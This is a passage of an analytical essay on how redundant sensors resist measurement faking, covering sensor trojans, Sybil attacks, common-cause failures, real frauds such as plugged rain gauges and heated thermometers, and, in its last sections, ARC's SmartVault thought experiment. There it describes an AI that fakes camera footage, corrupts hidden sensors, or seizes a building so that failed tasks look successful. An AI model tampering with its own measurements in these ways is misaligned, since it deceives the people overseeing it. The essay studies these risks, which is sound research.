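| 1 | the supplier | €30,000 |
| 2 | one supplier and 1 sensor | €32,000 |
| 4 | two suppliers and 1 sensor | €62,000 |
| 5 | two suppliers and 11 sensors | €82,000 |
| 10 | 51 sensors | €102,000 |

Going from one supplier to two adds only €2,000 to the cost of an attack, because bribing one supplier still gives the attacker half the sensors, and one more is enough to control the median. With ten suppliers, a €30,000 bribe gets the attacker ten sensors that would cost €20,000 to corrupt one at a time, so bribery no longer pays. It pays again if the network grows to 1,000 sensors from the same ten suppliers. Bribing five suppliers and corrupting one more sensor would then cost €152,000, whereas corrupting 501 sensors one at a time would cost about €1 million.

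Each layer of the system sets a ceiling on the cost of faking a measurement, and the lowest ceiling applies. Ten suppliers are no help if they all write to one archive that somebody can break into for €30,000. But sharing does little harm if $S$, the cost of corrupting the shared component, is large. An owner can concentrate the security budget on a single archive, and a ceiling of €5 million would rarely matter. Sharing is worrying when the component is cheap to corrupt and nobody has noticed that it is shared.

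### What sensors can share

Sensors can share a weak point before anyone installs them. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the circuits of 14 commercial sensors so that an outside physical signal, such as light or sound, would make them misreport. The sensors covered six measuring principles and included thermometers, microphones, pressure gauges and infrared detectors. Until the signal came, their readings matched those of unaltered sensors to better than 97%, within the error that makers of such sensors normally allow. An altered infrared detector at an office door correctly registered all 47 people who passed in four hours. When the signal came, the alteration worked in 82% to 100% of trials, depending on the sensor. A designer, factory, assembler or repair technician could make such a change, and any of them may handle thousands of units.

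This attack doesn't quite fit the ceiling model, because the attacker still has to send a signal to each sensor, from distances that Wang and colleagues give as 20 cm to about 5 metres. If reaching each sensor costs $t$, the total is $S + kt$, which keeps rising as the network grows, though more slowly than $kc$ if $t$ is less than $c$. For fifty weather stations scattered across a country, travel might cost more than the bribe at the factory. The experiments also leave $S$ unknown, because Wang and colleagues built prototypes, mostly on separate circuit boards, and did not try to slip them into a real supply chain.

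Inside a device, sensors commonly send their readings to a processor over a bus, a set of wires that several sensors can share. *SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026) compares four places where tampering might be noticed: the sensor's side of the bus, the processor's side, the processor's memory, and the device's outgoing reports. If an intruder splices hardware into the bus and alters the sensor's replies, the evidence should appear on the processor's side. If the intruder uses that hardware to alter a command on its way to the sensor, only an observer on the sensor's side would see the false command. Malicious software that changes a value in memory leaves no trace on the bus, and a good enough imitation of the sensor may leave no trace at any digital observation point.

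These are predictions, since More and colleagues have built and tested their apparatus but have not yet run the attacks. They have shown that a spliced-in device can be hard to notice. While passing genuine readings along, it added about 8 microseconds to an exchange that normally takes 935 and did not change the processor's schedule of readings. A second program that checks the processor's data from the same side of the bus would therefore add little protection against changes made upstream.

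Sensors can also share the terminal that relays their readings. In the power-grid experiment by Teixeira and colleagues, this sharing reduced the number of break-ins an attacker needed only from seven to five. The reduction depends on how many of the readings the attacker must falsify pass through the same terminal, not on how many meters report to each terminal. At the Paris weather station, warming the air in the enclosure would have corrupted the readings of all ten thermometers if ten had been placed there.

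A central store can make the number of sensors almost irrelevant, because seven edits to one database are hardly more work than one. But the edits Teixeira and colleagues made also affected another program in the control centre, which predicts what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. Its warnings rose from 2 to 27 as the false shift grew to 150 megawatts. The warnings were not about tampering, but they could have led an operator to check the readings or take an unnecessary corrective step.

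One company's channel can also serve a huge number of devices. In mid-May 2026, some 400,000 weather stations stopped because of a dispute between their maker, La Crosse Technology, and eMessage, which broadcast weather information to them, according to franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026). Nobody falsified anything, and the stations were receiving data rather than supplying it to a grader. But a company that can cut off 400,000 devices at once could presumably also send them all false data.

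### One party posing as many

A grader who accepts readings from strangers over a network also faces the risk that one laptop is faking forty thermometers. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that one participant can always pose as several unless a central authority vouches for identities or everyone meets conditions that Douceur considers unrealistic in a large system.

Without an authority, two distant participants can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not have done alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one machine needs for one. Douceur proved that a cheat with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant can still pass as ten participants. He also proved that if the grader doesn't test everyone at the same time, the cheat can pass as any number of participants by using the same machine for each test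 in turn.

Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this. If a newcomer needs $q$ participants to vouch for it, a group of cheats that holds $q$ identities can create as many more as it likes. If the honest participants test newcomers at different times, even the weakest cheat can get $q$ of them to vouch for one false identity and another $q$ to vouch for the next.

If each cheat can pass as ten participants, then ten cheats among a hundred participants have 100 votes against 90 and control the median. In the ceiling model, false identities push $c$ towards zero, so a large $k$ no longer gives protection. Certifying identities raises $c$ again, but the certifying authority then becomes a shared weak point with its own $S$. Douceur adds that a system can depend on an authority without its designers giving it much thought. One storage network identified its members by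 their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocated the addresses. A proposed change to the addressing rules would have undermined it.

His argument assumes that the grader has no direct physical link to the participants, so it doesn't apply to sensors that the grader's own technicians installed and can count in person.

### More devices, more ways in

A large network also gives an attacker more devices to try, which helps if the measurement is the maximum of the readings but hardly helps if it is the median. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian found a similar difference among systems that several people maintain. Adding builders to a city's wall tends to make the city safer if the wall's strength depends on the sum of their efforts, but less safe if the wall's height varies and the enemy will attack at the lowest point.

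This is because the builder with the lowest costs determines the outcome when efforts are summed, while the builder with the highest costs determines it when only the lowest point counts. A larger group is likely to include someone whose costs are higher still. In Varian's model, if all the builders are identical and each decides alone how hard to work, adding more of them changes nothing in either case. An owner expanding a sensor network should therefore worry less about the number of new devices than about whether some of them are less well protected than the old ones.

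Adding sensors can even lower the ceiling $S$. Suppose an intruder who gets into any one sensor can then reach the central archive, and each sensor has a 2% chance of still using its factory password. The chance that at least one sensor is open to the intruder is 18% with 10 sensors and 98% with 200. A median protects the grade from one open sensor's false reading, but not from an intruder who has used that sensor to reach the other sensors' readings. As the owner adds sensors, the corruption cost would first rise with $kc$, then level off at $S$, and then fall as $S$ falls. The owner can avoid this by allowing each sensor only to submit its own readings.

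### Diversity as a remedy

People who favour large networks can reply that sensors don't have to share this much. A grader can buy different makes, from different owners, that measure by different physical principles and report by different routes, so that no single break-in lets an attacker fake enough readings. Reliability engineers have long studied how far this works, because accidents also disable several machines at once. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a common-cause failure as two or more components failing together through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. If damp ruins two thermometers in the same room, the damp is the cause and the shared room is the coupling mechanism.

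The simplest estimate assumes that each component fails with probability $Q$ and that a fraction $\beta$ of those failures disable the whole group. The probability that all $n$ components fail is then roughly

$$\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^n + \beta Q.$$

With $Q = 1\%$ and $\beta = 15\%$, the probability that all components fail is 0.157% for two components and 0.150% for either three or a hundred. If failures were independent, three components would all fail only one time in a million. $\beta Q$ limits how much redundancy helps against accidents, just as $S$ limits how much it helps against attackers.

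A $\beta$ of 15% is realistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), whose figures Lundteigen (2016) reproduces, covers equipment in the petroleum industry. Among 1,746 instruments measuring level, pressure, temperature and flow, the instruments' own diagnostics missed 112 dangerous failures, 32 of which had common causes. Hauge and colleagues suggested a $\beta$ of 15%, compared with 6% in the industry's 2013 handbook. In all seven equipment groups, the new value was more than double the old one. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values with more recent data, but a correction of that size suggests that even specialists had been underestimating the share of failures with common causes.

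The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, uses a finer method that allows for failures of part of a group. Its analysts calculate $\alpha_k$, the fraction of failure events in which exactly $k$ components fail together. For three components, the probability that all fail is

$$(\alpha_1 Q)^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}(\alpha_1 Q)(\alpha_2 Q) + \alpha_3 Q.$$

If 90% of events involve one component, 7% involve two and 3% involve all three, then with $Q = 1\%$ the total is about 0.031%. Nearly all of that comes from the 3% of events that involve all three.

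The NRC's handbook tells analysts to look for coupling through service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. It warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Partial diversity can also fail. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on both a pump driven by an electric motor and one driven by a turbine. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in sensors. Their 14 sensors worked on six physical principles, but most sensors contain similar amplifiers and filters, and many of the alterations occurred in those parts.

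Separate surroundings and separate systems appear to remove much of the coupling between pieces of equipment, even when the equipment is alike. The NRC's staff reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in more than one reactor unit. The handbook's method therefore divides estimates of shared failure by ten when the components belong to different units. The review was preliminary, and it may have missed some connections because the database records events unit by unit.

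These figures come from accidental failures, but an attacker looks for shared causes on purpose. A shared password that has never caused a failure contributes nothing to $\beta$ but may be the cheapest way to falsify every reading. So the list of coupling factors is more useful against tampering than the estimated probabilities. Diversity doesn't help if the maximum determines the grade, because an attacker facing ten suppliers then has ten companies to approach and needs to corrupt only one.

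### Testing for independence

Years of agreement between sensors do not prove that they are independent. Separate sensors agree because they measure the same thing, but two copies of one sensor's reading, reported under different names, agree even more closely. The differences between readings are more informative. If two thermometers each have a random error of about 0.3 °C, their readings should typically differ by about 0.4 °C. If the readings never differ by more than 0.05 °C, they probably come from the same thermometer.

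Even normal-looking disagreements can't rule out a hidden alteration like the one Wang and colleagues built. Until someone triggers the alteration, an altered batch of sensors would produce almost the same readings as a clean batch. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them. A grader who initially put the chance of alteration at 2% should still put it at about 2% after ten years of good agreement, unless an attacker would probably have used the alteration by then.

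Interfering with the system reveals more than watching it. More and colleagues needed to be sure that their two observation points on the bus were on separate wires, because a wiring mistake would have produced plausible records and no error message. They counted about 50 exchanges a second on the processor's side and 170 on the sensor's side, two rates that a single wire could not have carried at once. Then they disconnected the processor, and the traffic on the sensor's side continued. A grader can test a whole network in a similar way by switching off one supplier's server for an hour and seeing which supposedly separate readings stop. The dispute over the La Crosse stations was an unplanned test of this sort.

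Switching things off reveals only live connections, so it would not show that two makes of thermometer contain the same altered amplifier. To find that, the grader would also have to trace where the parts came from and compare sample units with a trusted one. Wang and colleagues think such comparisons could expose the larger alterations, but that the smallest could pass for ordinary manufacturing variation. Testers can also expose a sensor to unusual light, sound and radio signals, though they can't realistically try every pattern and duration that might set it off. An inspection also goes out of date, since a repair technician can alter a sensor that was clean when it arrived.

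## The view that faking only has to cost more than it pays

Economists and market designers usually assume that somebody could fake almost any measurement, and they ask whether anybody would profit from doing it. On this view, a grader who can never rule out a bribed repair technician can still try to make the bribe unprofitable. A corruption cost of €30,000 is ample protection for a €5,000 prize but very little for a €5 million one.

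### When faking pays

Let $G$ be what the faker gains if the grader accepts the false result, $p$ the chance of that happening, $L$ the loss if the faker gets caught instead, and $C$ the corruption cost. Faking pays when

$$pG - (1-p)L > C.$$

Because $L$ accounts for the risk of punishment, $C$ covers only money, effort and access in this section. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C+L}{G+L}.$$

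If $C$ is at least as large as $G$, the right-hand side is 1 or more, and faking has no expected net gain even if it is certain to succeed. If $C$ is smaller, the grader has to rely on the chance of catching the faker and on the penalty.

A measuring network changes two of these quantities. It raises $C$ when the faker has to corrupt more sensors, and it lowers $p$ because each extra sensor is another chance to be seen or to leave readings that don't agree. It does nothing to $G$. The smallest prize worth faking for is

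$$G^* = \frac{C + (1-p)L}{p},$$

and a grader who doubles $G^*$ by adding sensors is no safer if the prize has doubled in the meantime.

A bigger prize doesn't always encourage faking, though. A gambler can't honestly make Paris warmer, but a contractor can usually do the job. If honest work costs $W$ and always succeeds, faking beats it only when

$$W - C > (1-p)(G+L),$$

that is, when the effort saved is worth more than the expected loss from failing. Suppose a job costs €6,000 to do and €1,000 to fake, and a fake has an 80% chance of success and a €10,000 penalty for failure. If the job pays €10,000, faking saves €5,000 and risks an expected €4,000, so the contractor fakes it. If the job pays €20,000, the expected loss is €6,000 and the contractor does the work. Raising the prize is therefore dangerous mainly where the person being graded can't achieve the real result, or can achieve it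 only at great expense.

The condition also assumes that a faker either collects the prize or gets caught, but Polymarket let the Paris payouts stand while the police investigated. If $q$ is the chance of being paid and $r$ is the chance of being punished, before or after payment, faking is profitable when $qG - rL > C$.

### Paris with more stations

The winning trader on 15 April made about $21,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that heating one thermometer costs $500 in equipment and travel, each visit to a station has a 10% chance of being discovered, and a faker who gets caught loses the equivalent of $100,000 in fines, legal fees and prison time. Suppose also that the contract pays on the median of several stations' daily highs, so the faker has to heat more than half of them.

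| Stations | Stations to heat | Chance of escaping notice | Expected profit on a $21,000 prize | Smallest prize worth faking for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | $8,400 | $11,700 |
| 3 | 2 | 81% | −$3,000 | $24,700 |
| 5 | 3 | 73% | −$13,300 | $39,200 |
| 9 | 5 | 59% | −$31,100 | $73,600 |

Three stations would have been enough to make this fraud lose money on average. Almost all of the protection comes from the risk of discovery. Going from one station to five adds $17,100 to the expected penalty but only $1,000 to the cost of equipment and travel.

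The prize could easily have been larger. According to The Straits Times, traders bet a total of roughly $1.4 million on the two suspicious days. If one trader could win $700,000 on a single day, faking would be very profitable even against nine stations, and the contract would need 37 to deter it. That is a fairly modest increase for a prize 33 times as large, because each extra visit multiplies the chance of escape by 0.9. This holds only if each visit carries a separate risk of discovery. If all 37 stations reported to one archive, and breaking into it cost $30,000 and carried a single 10% risk of discovery, the faker would expect to clear about $590,000.

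### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas

Two ranchers in south-eastern Colorado tried something similar with rain. The US government subsidises pasture insurance that pays out when measured rainfall is below a chosen share of the long-run average, whether or not the grass grew. The Colorado Sun, drawing on court filings and interviews, reports that the government divides the region into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four weather stations. A policy costs roughly $200 for each $2,000 of possible payout, and the government pays about half of that $200.

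*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, a 2024 release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, describes how Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. They covered the gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. By the end of June 2017 they had received about $3 million. Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims. Esch went to prison for two months and Jagers for six.

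If they had got away with it, they would have kept about $3 million. Instead, they ended up about $3.6 million worse off. Leaving aside prison and the cost of the scheme, it was a good bet for anyone who put the chance of getting away with it above 55%. The financial penalty also came more than six years after they received the money.

The number of gauges did make the fraud harder. The group had to reach stations scattered over thousands of square miles, often just before a storm, so it needed accomplices. One of them, a farmhand named Mark Fox, blackmailed Esch for years. Esch paid him at least $18,000 in cash, plus bail money, and Fox at one point demanded $21 million. Fox then became a whistleblower anyway. If every few extra sensors require another accomplice, and every accomplice can expose the fraud, a network can lower $p$ even when nobody compares its readings.

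The readings raised little suspicion. Forecasters watched storms pass over gauges that recorded nothing, and technicians filed more than a dozen repair tickets for silicone plugs, baking pans and metal plates. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office, told The Colorado Sun that it hadn't occurred to her staff that people were tampering with the gauges. She had never seen another case in 31 years. Crop insurance investigators, who had noticed warning signs in the claims, made the connection to money.

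The fakers also didn't respond much to signs that they might be caught. Jagers's son put a cake pan over a gauge in March 2017, found it gone when he came back after the storm, and presumed that somebody had noticed. Tampering in the area continued through April. If a grader sets penalties on the assumption that fakers calculate $p$ carefully, the penalties may deter less faking than the grader expects.

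The case establishes the methods, the payout and the punishment better than a statistical study could. The main objection to generalising from it is that it is a single fraud, which we know about because it failed. It doesn't show how many similar schemes succeeded, or whether eight gauges in each square would have deterred the ranchers.

### Automatic pollution monitors in China

Statistical studies can look for faking even when nobody has been caught. China's central government judged air quality partly from figures that local governments reported, and then automated the monitoring city by city. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the changeover in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* They ran 654 regression discontinuity designs, each of which looks for a sudden jump on the day of automation after allowing for gradual trends.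 There was no reason to expect the weather or the factories to change on exactly that day, so a jump should reflect the change in monitoring.

Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic figures were right, the earlier ones were about a quarter too low. Online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%, so residents seem to have thought their air was cleaner than it was.

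Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced these results and found that they held with different weather data and statistical specifications. They also checked a satellite measure of particles in the air, which showed no jump in the full sample and only a negligible one in a sub-sample under one alternative treatment of the weather. So the air had probably not become dirtier on the day the new monitors started.

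This design comes close to isolating the effect of making readings harder to alter, since the officials and their incentives stayed the same when the monitors were replaced. The main objection is that the equipment itself also changed. If the automatic monitors read higher than the old ones for technical reasons, the readings would also jump, and satellite data showing no change in the air would fit either that explanation or the end of cheating.

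Older evidence makes cheating the more likely explanation for at least part of the jump. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined daily pollution reports by Chinese cities from 2001 to 2010. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if pollution stayed below a cut-off. Unmanipulated readings should fall just above the cut-off about as often as just below it, but the PM10 figures from about half of the cities showed a suspicious break there. There is no reason to expect a badly calibrated instrument to produce a break at an administrative cut-off.

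Ghanem and Zhang's test, however, detects only faking that leaves a break in the figures at the cut-off. A city that took a tenth off every reading would leave no break and would pass, so the test can't show how much of the later 35% was faked. Ghanem and Zhang also found that suspicious reporting tended to occur on days when it was hardest to detect, as the condition predicts for officials who want a high $p$.

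### Night lights and reported growth

A government that reports its own economic growth controls the surveys, the statisticians and often the press, but not other countries' satellites. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used satellite data to estimate how much autocracies exaggerate their growth. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and combine night-time brightness from American military weather satellites, economic output from the World Bank, and political freedom from the Freedom House index.

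The central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage rise in reported output that goes with a 1% rise in light. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10% rise in light goes with 3% growth in democracies and 4% in autocracies. If the true relationship is the same in both, and democracies report honestly, the extra point is exaggeration. Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. (That this matches the Chinese pollution figure is a coincidence.)

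One objection is that the true relationship between light and output may differ between autocracies and democracies. An autocracy might grow by building steelworks, which add a lot of output but little light. Errors in the satellite data could also mislead. *Lost in Translation?*, a 2025 review of economics research using night lights, works through examples of this problem. Random error in the light readings makes the measured elasticity smaller than the true one. If the readings were noisier for democracies, autocracies would seem to exaggerate even if every government reported honestly.

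Martinez controlled for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development, and the gap remained. The pattern of the gap is a more persuasive reply. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, Martinez found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid. A poor country that wants aid has a reason to avoid looking rich, and losing eligibility removes that reason without changing the country's street lighting. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez added that autocracies exaggerate public investment and government consumption, but not figures that outsiders can check, such as trade. Steelworks can't easily explain all of this, but a faker who weighs the gain against the chance of exposure would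 behave this way.

The satellites did not stop the exaggeration. A second instrument lowers $p$ only if the people handing out the reward consult it, and for most of these years few of them did. That neglect may also partly explain why the light data were so clean, since nobody was paying governments for brightness and they had no reason to fake it. If lenders began to set interest rates using satellite light data, some finance ministry would presumably start floodlighting empty motorways to raise its reading. Doing this across a whole country would be expensive, but doing it in a single province would probably be affordable.

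### What prediction markets changed in 2026

Polymarket's move from Charles de Gaulle to Le Bourget still left a faker with only one station to corrupt, though perhaps one that is harder to reach. Contracts elsewhere still used single stations too. One for Austin, Texas, on 14 June 2026 depended on the day's highest reading at one airport station, according to the rules given by Struct, a site that lists market data. Only 45 traders took part, trading $590 in all. A share of that is too little to make heating a thermometer worthwhile, so a single gauge is good enough for a market that small.

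Kalshi, a rival American site, now settles some of its contracts using readings from a new supplier, The Weather Company, under an agreement it announced on 27 August 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reports that before Kalshi uses the readings, the company compares them with nearby stations and weather models and screens out physically implausible values. Its system takes in government observations and data from more than 400,000 personal weather stations.

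The number of stations a Kalshi contract now depends on varies by contract, and the public documents don't fully specify it. The Weather Company says that a value may come "from one official station" or be derived from several observation sources. Kalshi's *Weather Markets*, a help page for traders, says that hourly contracts settle on the value The Weather Company reports for the station coordinates named in the rules, such as those of O'Hare airport for Chicago. That wording would allow an estimate blended from several stations, but neither company has published a rule for averaging them. Most likely, the value is a single station's reading that has passed a check against nearby stations.

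The sources conflict over which data settle Kalshi's contracts on daily high temperatures. According to Kalshi's help page, the contracts settle on the US National Weather Service's final climate report. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, found a note on the New York contract that The Weather Company's data would replace that report from 14 August. The help page may be out of date, or the change may cover only some cities.

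Screening one station's readings can deter faking more than taking the median of several stations. In the invented Paris figures, suppose the contract keeps its single station but a check against the neighbours rejects four out of five false readings, with no extra risk of punishment. The chance of being paid falls from 90% to 18%, and the smallest prize worth faking for rises from $11,700 to about $58,000. Using the median of five stations raises it only to $39,200. Such a check ought to reject a jump of 5 °C in twelve minutes that no neighbour shares, but it would be much less likely to catch an extra half a degree on a day when half a degree decides the bet.

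As another safeguard, Kalshi may delay settling a daily contract if the reported high differs from the six-hour or 24-hour highs in the METAR, the coded weather report that airports issue. This check would catch a clerk's error or a forged summary. But it would usually miss a heater placed beside the thermometer, because the two figures normally come from the same station and the heater would raise both.

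The personal stations could also be a weakness. A trader could buy a few cheap ones, set them up near the airport and use them to confirm the false reading, much as one participant can pose as many in a computer network. How well this would work depends on how much weight The Weather Company gives personal stations, which it hasn't disclosed.

The money at stake is growing. Kalshi told Claims Journal that trading in its weather and climate contracts had risen 500% in a year and was on track for $1.1 billion annually. That total covers many contracts and days, so it doesn't show how much one faker could win. Still, a check that was adequate last year may not be enough for this year's bets.

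### Where deterrence fails

A grader can limit its own payouts but not what other people stake on the same reading. Ruben Hallali, the meteorologist who reported the Paris anomalies, was watching that station because his firm certifies insurance policies for clients at the airport. These policies pay automatically when specified weather conditions are met, with no proof of loss. Someone who corrupts one sensor might collect from an insurer and two betting sites at once, and each of them would underestimate $G$ if it looked only at its own contract. Large private deals make these stakes harder to track. Benzinga reports that block trades let institutions make large trades away from Kalshi's central order book. It is also hard to put a limit on the gain for an autocrat who needs good growth figures to stay in power.

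Some fakers face no penalty. A trader using an anonymous account in another country may be out of reach, and a ruler who appoints the judges certainly is. With $L = 0$ in the Paris example, three stations no longer deter a $21,000 fraud, and the contract would need 23. For an AI system in training, the nearest thing to a penalty is a lower reward, which trainers can apply only to the fakes they catch. Training then discourages those fakes but still rewards undetected ones as much as before, so it may push the system towards fakes with a higher $p$.

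Graders also have to estimate $p$ from the frauds they know about, which are disproportionately the clumsy ones. A dozen plugged and covered rain gauges are easier to find than one gauge carefully adjusted to read 10% low. Stark's single case in 31 years could mean that tampering is rare or that it is rarely detected. Routine audits may not help much. The Colorado Sun reports that the US Department of Agriculture's review of crop insurance payments for 2022 found no errors related to fraud. But if auditors check a rainfall claim against the recorded rainfall, a claim based on a blocked gauge will look correct.

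The Chinese and night-light studies are less exposed to this bias because they estimate the total discrepancy instead of counting culprits. This requires a second measurement that the faker didn't corrupt, which many graders don't have. In Colorado, Fox claimed that the tampering had been going on since at least 2010, and once said that Esch had dated it to 2001. Prosecutors looked into the earlier years but ran into the statute of limitations, and nobody has established how much of the recorded drought was real.

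## The view that a strong enough optimiser can fool any set of sensors

The threat of prison may deter a rancher, but it won't affect an AI system that picks whichever plan has the best predicted readings, unless somebody builds the punishment into the score. Some alignment theorists therefore don't expect deterrence to protect a grade from such a system, and don't want to rely on extra sensors either. They worry about measurement tampering, in which the graded AI corrupts several measurements so that a failed task looks successful. A person would probably need something like forty break-ins to fool forty independent sensors, but an AI that plans well enough might fool all forty with one sequence of actions. A grader who had estimated the corruption cost by counting sensors would then have badly overestimated it.

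Much of the published argument comes from ARC, and in particular from its founder, Paul Christiano.

### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond. Its many sensors, locks, motors and other devices could together stop even a very sophisticated robbery, but they are too complicated for a person to operate. The owner therefore leaves that to an AI and watches the diamond through a camera.

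The AI uses a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A second model, trained on people's ratings, scores how good the predicted footage looks. A search procedure runs many sequences through both models, and the AI carries out the one with the highest score. People can't understand most of the sequences, but they can see whether the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal.

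The score depends on the video, not on where the diamond is. Suppose the best real defence against some robber would keep the diamond in view with 90% probability, while playing old footage into the camera would show a diamond with 99% probability. The search picks the old footage. If the owner installs more cameras that also film one another, the best fake might work only 30% of the time, and the search goes back to defending the diamond. Sensors therefore protect the ground truth as long as the best fake the AI can find scores lower than the best real defence.

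The margin can disappear as the AI improves. In this invented example, the owner keeps the same cameras and upgrades the AI three times.

| Version of the AI | Best real defence | Best fake | What the search picks | How often the owner sees a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | the defence | 90% |
| 2 | 93% | 60% | the defence | 93% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | the defence | 95% |
| 4 | 96% | 97% | the fake | 97% |

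The owner sees steady improvement throughout. With version 4, the AI has stopped defending the diamond, but its record on camera is the best yet.

Adding cameras between versions would delay the switch, but it would also change which fakes remain. The owner can only close off the fakes that somebody has noticed. Once the small ones no longer work, the remaining ones may be drastic, such as seizing control of the building and everyone in it. This is why ARC warns that repeated hardening can lead to a long period of success and then a sudden catastrophe.

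The switch might be less sudden than in the table. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and an AI would presumably start by faking the hardest ones, while it was still clumsy enough to get caught. That would warn the owner, who could easily respond by just buying another camera and carrying on.

Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they are unwilling to rely on them. Sensors may stop working against a sophisticated enough planner, and ARC wants methods that hold up in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues also think an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it is in an unnecessarily dangerous position. The owner could refuse to use this sort of AI, but if it turns out to be very effective, somebody else will have a strong incentive to build it.

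### Asking the AI what happened

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the AI whether the video is genuine. If a predictor correctly forecasts what a covered camera will show, its calculations presumably include the fact that something will cover the camera. They would add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on easy cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in hard ones.

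The difficulty is that two different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, expresses the predictor's information about the room in human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. They give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, but different answers when a fake is good enough to fool people.

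Labelling errors make things worse. If people label 10,000 training cases and get 50 of them wrong, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels while the direct translator matches only 9,950, so training favours the simulator. The simulator doesn't help the owner, because it classifies as real every fake that would have fooled the owner anyway.

### Counterexamples to extra sensors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests ideas by having one person propose a method and another try to describe a situation in which it would fail. Christiano takes the second role in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). Most of the proposals try to fix the reporter by adding more sensors or more tests.

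The first countermeasure is to hold some sensors out of training. The owner installs extra microphones or seismographs, never trains the AI to predict them, and shows their readings only to the people who label the training answers. Those people should catch fakes that the cameras miss. Christiano worries that training would then produce a better human simulator, one that predicts the hidden sensors too and reports what a person would conclude from all of them. The AI might spot the sensors, or infer their positions from what it has learned about the owner's past behaviour. It doesn't have to be right about which ones exist, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and assume that somebody is looking.

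The owner can respond by keeping every record of the hidden sensors out of the training data. This should help against a narrow system, but it is less likely to work against an AI that has learned a lot about human society, because it's hard to teach a system about people without also teaching it about sensors such as microphones.

A second proposal replaces hidden sensors with hypothetical ones. The owner installs real sensors at random places, trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then asks for the readings of hundreds of sensors that nobody has built. But every description in training matched a real sensor. If the AI can tell that a described sensor doesn't exist, its natural prediction may be what the file would contain if somebody had typed in a false description, which could be anything. Christiano adds that even a perfect answer might be useless, because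 if the AI corrupts every sensor it finds, a hypothetical sensor would have shown the corrupted value too, had it existed.

He also describes a fake that no sensor could expose. The AI secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies. If somebody breaks an egg to check, the machines produce the sound of cracking and then a yolk.

Instead of relying on sensors installed in advance, the owner could investigate afterwards, perhaps by asking another AI to design an experiment that would reveal a fake. For example, it might explain how to build an X-ray machine, which might then show that the room is empty. This fails if the original AI has also corrupted whatever records the experiment or the equipment that carries it out. Christiano argues that the AI may not need to keep those cameras and equipment working for its own use, because by then it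 could have built other tools, or could hide the real information in fine details of a video that looks innocent to people. The experiment itself can also do the tampering. If an AI can make any room look suspicious by "testing" it, the owner can't treat a suspicious result as evidence of a fake.

The owner could therefore ask for the shortest sequence of actions that makes the room look wrong, and treat a short one as evidence of tampering. Making an honest room look wrong should take longer, because the AI has to tamper from scratch, whereas in a faked room it only has to undo some of the fake.

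Christiano supposes that after $10N + 100$ steps of tampering, it takes $N$ steps to undo the work and reveal it. The smallest value of $10N + 100$ is 100, so an honest room needs about 100 steps before it looks wrong. A room with $T$ steps of tampering needs

$$N = \frac{T - 100}{10}.$$

| Steps the AI spent tampering | Steps needed to make the room look wrong |
|---|---|
| none (an honest room) | 100 |
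| 200 | 10 |
| 600 | 50 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |

The measure catches the small fakes easily. At 1,100 steps, the figure Christiano uses, the fake and the honest room tie, and beyond that the fake looks cleaner. (If 100 steps of crude vandalism would make the faked room look wrong as well, the tie simply continues, and the measure still can't separate the two.)

In general, if tampering takes $aN + b$ steps, the crossover comes at $b(a+1)$. It comes later when fakes take longer to build relative to the time needed to undo them, but there is always a crossover. In this example, an owner who limited the AI to 1,000 steps would be safe. Nobody knows what limit would be safe for a real vault, or whether the relationship is even roughly linear.

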